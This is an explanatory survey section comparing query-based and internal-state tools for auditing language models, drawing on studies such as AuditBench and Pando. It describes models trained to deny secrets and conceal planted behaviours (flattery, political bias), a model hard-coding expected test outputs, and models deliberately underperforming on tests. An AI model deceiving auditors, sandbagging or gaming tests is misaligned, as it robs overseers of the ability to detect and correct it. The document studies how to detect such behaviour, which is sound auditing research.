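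Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three kinds of model to use a secret while denying that they knew it:

- One gave hints about a secret word, such as "gold".
- One followed an encoded instruction in the prompt.
- One answered as if it knew the user's gender.

A smaller language model then had to guess the secret. When the models were answering ordinary questions, information from the logit lens or a sparse autoencoder usually improved the guesses. The same kind of information from the models before they learned the secrets generally didn't help.

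When the researchers asked for the secret directly, prefilling and having the model write the user's message worked best. They succeeded over 90% of the time for the encoded instruction and the user's gender. Internal tools helped less, probably because a model can refuse a direct question without retrieving the secret, which leaves little to find in its hidden states. No method worked well on direct questions about the secret word, although prefilling worked better when the researchers asked for the word in another language.

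### Thirteen sets of tools on 56 models

In *AuditBench*, the largest of these comparisons, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained each model not to confess its behaviour. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model, which could chat with each model and use one additional tool. It succeeded if any of its ten final guesses described the behaviour. The researchers ran every combination of model and tool 16 times.

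In the table, a "helper" is another language model that writes many varied prompts for the tool.

| Additional tool | Access | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Queries | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, with a helper | Queries | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's message, with a helper | Queries | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper | Queries | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without a helper | Queries | 34.5% to 35.0% |
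| Results from Petri, an automated testing tool | Queries | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | Internal | 22.3% |

(Honesty steering adds a vector to the hidden states that should make the model's answers more honest.)

No internal tool matched the three best query tools overall. Internal tools helped most with models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the milder training against confessing. For these models, the five internal tools averaged 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for chat alone and 86.6% for continuing plain text with a helper. After stronger training against confessing, internal tools did worse than chat alone by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

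Internal tools did help reveal particular behaviours. One model criticised proposals to regulate AI, which chat alone revealed in only 1 of 16 runs, sparse features in 8, and an activation oracle in 14. Prefilling with a helper revealed it in 15, so internal access wasn't necessary. Another model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. No internal tool helped to find this, but having a model with the same behaviour write the user's messages revealed it in 15 of 16 runs, because the invented users claimed to work at Anthropic.

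Sheshadri and colleagues also cite an experiment by Taylor and colleagues (2025) in which query access wasn't enough to identify models that deliberately performed badly on tests. This result shows an advantage for internal access only if an internal method succeeds on the same task.

### Planted decision trees

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) measured more precisely what internal tools add to a given set of answers. They trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car. Each model followed a hidden decision tree that used one to four of ten features. Some models also learned to explain their decisions correctly, some learned to give a false explanation, and the rest learned no explanation.

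An investigator saw ten random cases with the model's answers, sometimes with one more source of information, and then predicted the model's answers to new cases. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions.

| Additional information | No explanation learned | Correct explanation learned | False explanation learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's explanation, drawn out by prefilling | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
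| Relevance patching (a method based on gradients) | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Sparse features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

The model's own explanation was the most useful information if it was correct, but slightly harmful if it was false. Among the internal tools, only those based on gradients helped consistently. Zhong and colleagues found a likely reason by checking what the tools' scores reflected. Whether a feature was part of the hidden rule explained about 56% of the variation in the relevance-patching scores, but only 2% of the variation in the logit lens scores. The logit lens scores mostly depended on which feature was being scored, regardless of the rule.

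The paper also proves a limit on what an internal tool can add:

gain in best possible accuracy ≤ √(½ × I(Y; W | D, V, X))

Here Y is the model's answer to a new case X. D stands for the answers already seen, V for the model's explanation, and W for the tool's output. I is the information, in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits), that W adds about Y when X, D and V are known. If the tool adds no information, the gain is zero. A gain of five percentage points requires at least 0.005 nats.

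Making better use of the same ten answers helped about as much as gradients did. A program that searched for decision trees consistent with the answers, and let those trees vote, got 77.1%, 76.3% and 78.5% in the three settings. Its advantage was that it correctly assumed the rule was a decision tree.

The investigators also couldn't choose their queries. Someone who could might use 11 queries to test one case and then change each of its ten features, one at a time. This would reveal any feature that could reverse the decision on its own. The advantage of gradients over well-chosen queries may therefore be smaller than it appears in the table.

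### Why investigators don't use what a tool finds

A tool can produce relevant evidence without helping the investigator. In AuditBench, some investigators hardly used their tools. In two-thirds of the runs where they could have a model continue plain text, they never did. Others used prefilling to start a reply with words the model would probably have chosen anyway. The helper avoided these problems by writing varied prompts automatically.

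Some tools gave false leads. Under honesty steering, models often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the investigator pursued these instead of asking productive questions. This lowered the success rate by 11 percentage points on the models that were easiest to investigate.

Investigators also failed to turn correct evidence into a hypothesis. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test answers. Sparse features pointed to the input and output formats of competitive programming, which was close to the truth. But the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code instead of checking how the model handled tests.

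These failures also occur without internal access. Petri's summaries accurately described a model that grew more enthusiastic during a conversation, but investigators mistook this for flattery. A more capable investigator might make better use of both kinds of tool, so the AuditBench results don't set a permanent limit on what internal access can add.

### How the trait got into the model

The way researchers train a trait into a model can make the trait unusually easy or hard to find. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven training methods to give small language models the same three habits, such as mentioning submarines in military contexts. They adjusted the training so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often. Even so, the success of four internal methods, including activation oracles and the logit lens, varied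 widely with the training method.

Most such experiments add the trait in a separate round of training at the end. This study instead mixed it into the stage of original training in which the model learns to prefer some answers to others, which often made the trait harder to detect with internal tools. The trait was generally much harder to find in models that had learned it by imitating another model's answers. A tool's success on a trait added at the end may therefore overstate how well it would work on one that arose during ordinary training.

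Training can also damage a model in ways that affect the comparison. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, retrained 80 of the Pando models with a gentler method. The logit lens improved most on the models whose general abilities recovered most, so its poor results in the original experiment may be partly due to this damage.

Wang and colleagues then gave each medical model one of three biases: diagnosing women with rheumatoid arthritis, treating young patients aggressively, or giving Asian patients low doses. An automated investigator examined 163 of these models with queries alone or with one of three internal tools. All three tools helped it find the racial bias, but one of them, honesty steering, made the age bias harder to find. With queries alone, the investigator did better when the models' written reasoning mentioned the bias (rank correlation 0.79).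 How much internal access adds therefore depends partly on what is already visible in the model's answers.

### Behaviour that nobody trained in

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) searched for odd behaviour in models' responses to real users, rather than planting traits, and tested possible causes by editing the prompts. In one case, Gemma 3 27B gave the wrong range for the results of a function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 responses. Renaming the two parameters to "a" and "b" reduced the errors to 1 in 30, so the names had misled the model.

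They then asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict whether such edits would change a behaviour. Opus could read the conversation and, in some runs, use activation oracles, sparse features or written descriptions of the hidden states. None of these tools improved its predictions. Results were similar with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. For edits that changed the behaviour, the written descriptions stated the causal link in only 0.6% of cases. A planted trait is easier to notice because it often appears in the hidden states as a concept unrelated to the conversation. If "gold" keeps appearing while a model discusses the weather, an investigator has a good clue. By contrast, the parameter names in the programming example were already visible in the prompt.

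This experiment excluded activation patching and other interventions because they would come close to running the test that Opus had to predict. It also included only causes that prompt edits could reveal. To score an investigator, researchers need to know the right answer, which they can get by planting a trait or running queries. This makes it hard to test internal tools on natural behaviours that queries can't explain, where the tools would be most valuable.

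A possible example comes from an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English questions in Russian. Descriptions of its hidden states suggested that they persistently represented the user as a native Russian speaker. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the questions into English but not the answers. Karvonen and colleagues object that Opus could generate this hypothesis from a description of the behaviour alone. Even if it could, the developers needed the training data to confirm the cause.

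Asking a model about itself doesn't replace internal access either. Karvonen and colleagues trained two models to predict how prompt edits would change their own behaviour, and both improved. But in a separate test with Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, each model learned to predict the other's behaviour as well as the other did when trained on the same data. The models seem to have learned from the examples rather than from any special knowledge of their own hidden states.

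### Who has internal access now

Developers have full access to their own models and can use it before release. Anthropic used descriptions of hidden states in its safety audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. In October 2025, Cywiński and colleagues wrote that outside auditors usually got only query access to unreleased models.

Anyone with enough computing power can examine models with downloadable weights, such as Llama, Gemma and Qwen. For some models, including OLMo 2, the training data are public too. The computing power required still limits what people can do. Training a verbaliser requires reinforcement learning on two copies of a language model, and the verbaliser then writes hundreds of tokens for every hidden state it describes. Anthropic has released trained verbalisers for several open models.

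Usually, only the hospital or lender that runs a forest has internal access to it. A rejected loan applicant may not even have query access, since they see one decision and can't test other inputs. Publishing the forest would give applicants both kinds of access, but it could reveal information about the people in its training data.

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act. It can do so when a provider's documents aren't enough to determine whether the provider is complying with the Act, or to investigate EU-wide risks from the most capable models. The Commission can appoint independent experts and request access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The article doesn't mention weights or hidden states, but "further appropriate technical means" seems broad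 enough to include them. The power doesn't cover a lender's random forest, which isn't a general-purpose model.
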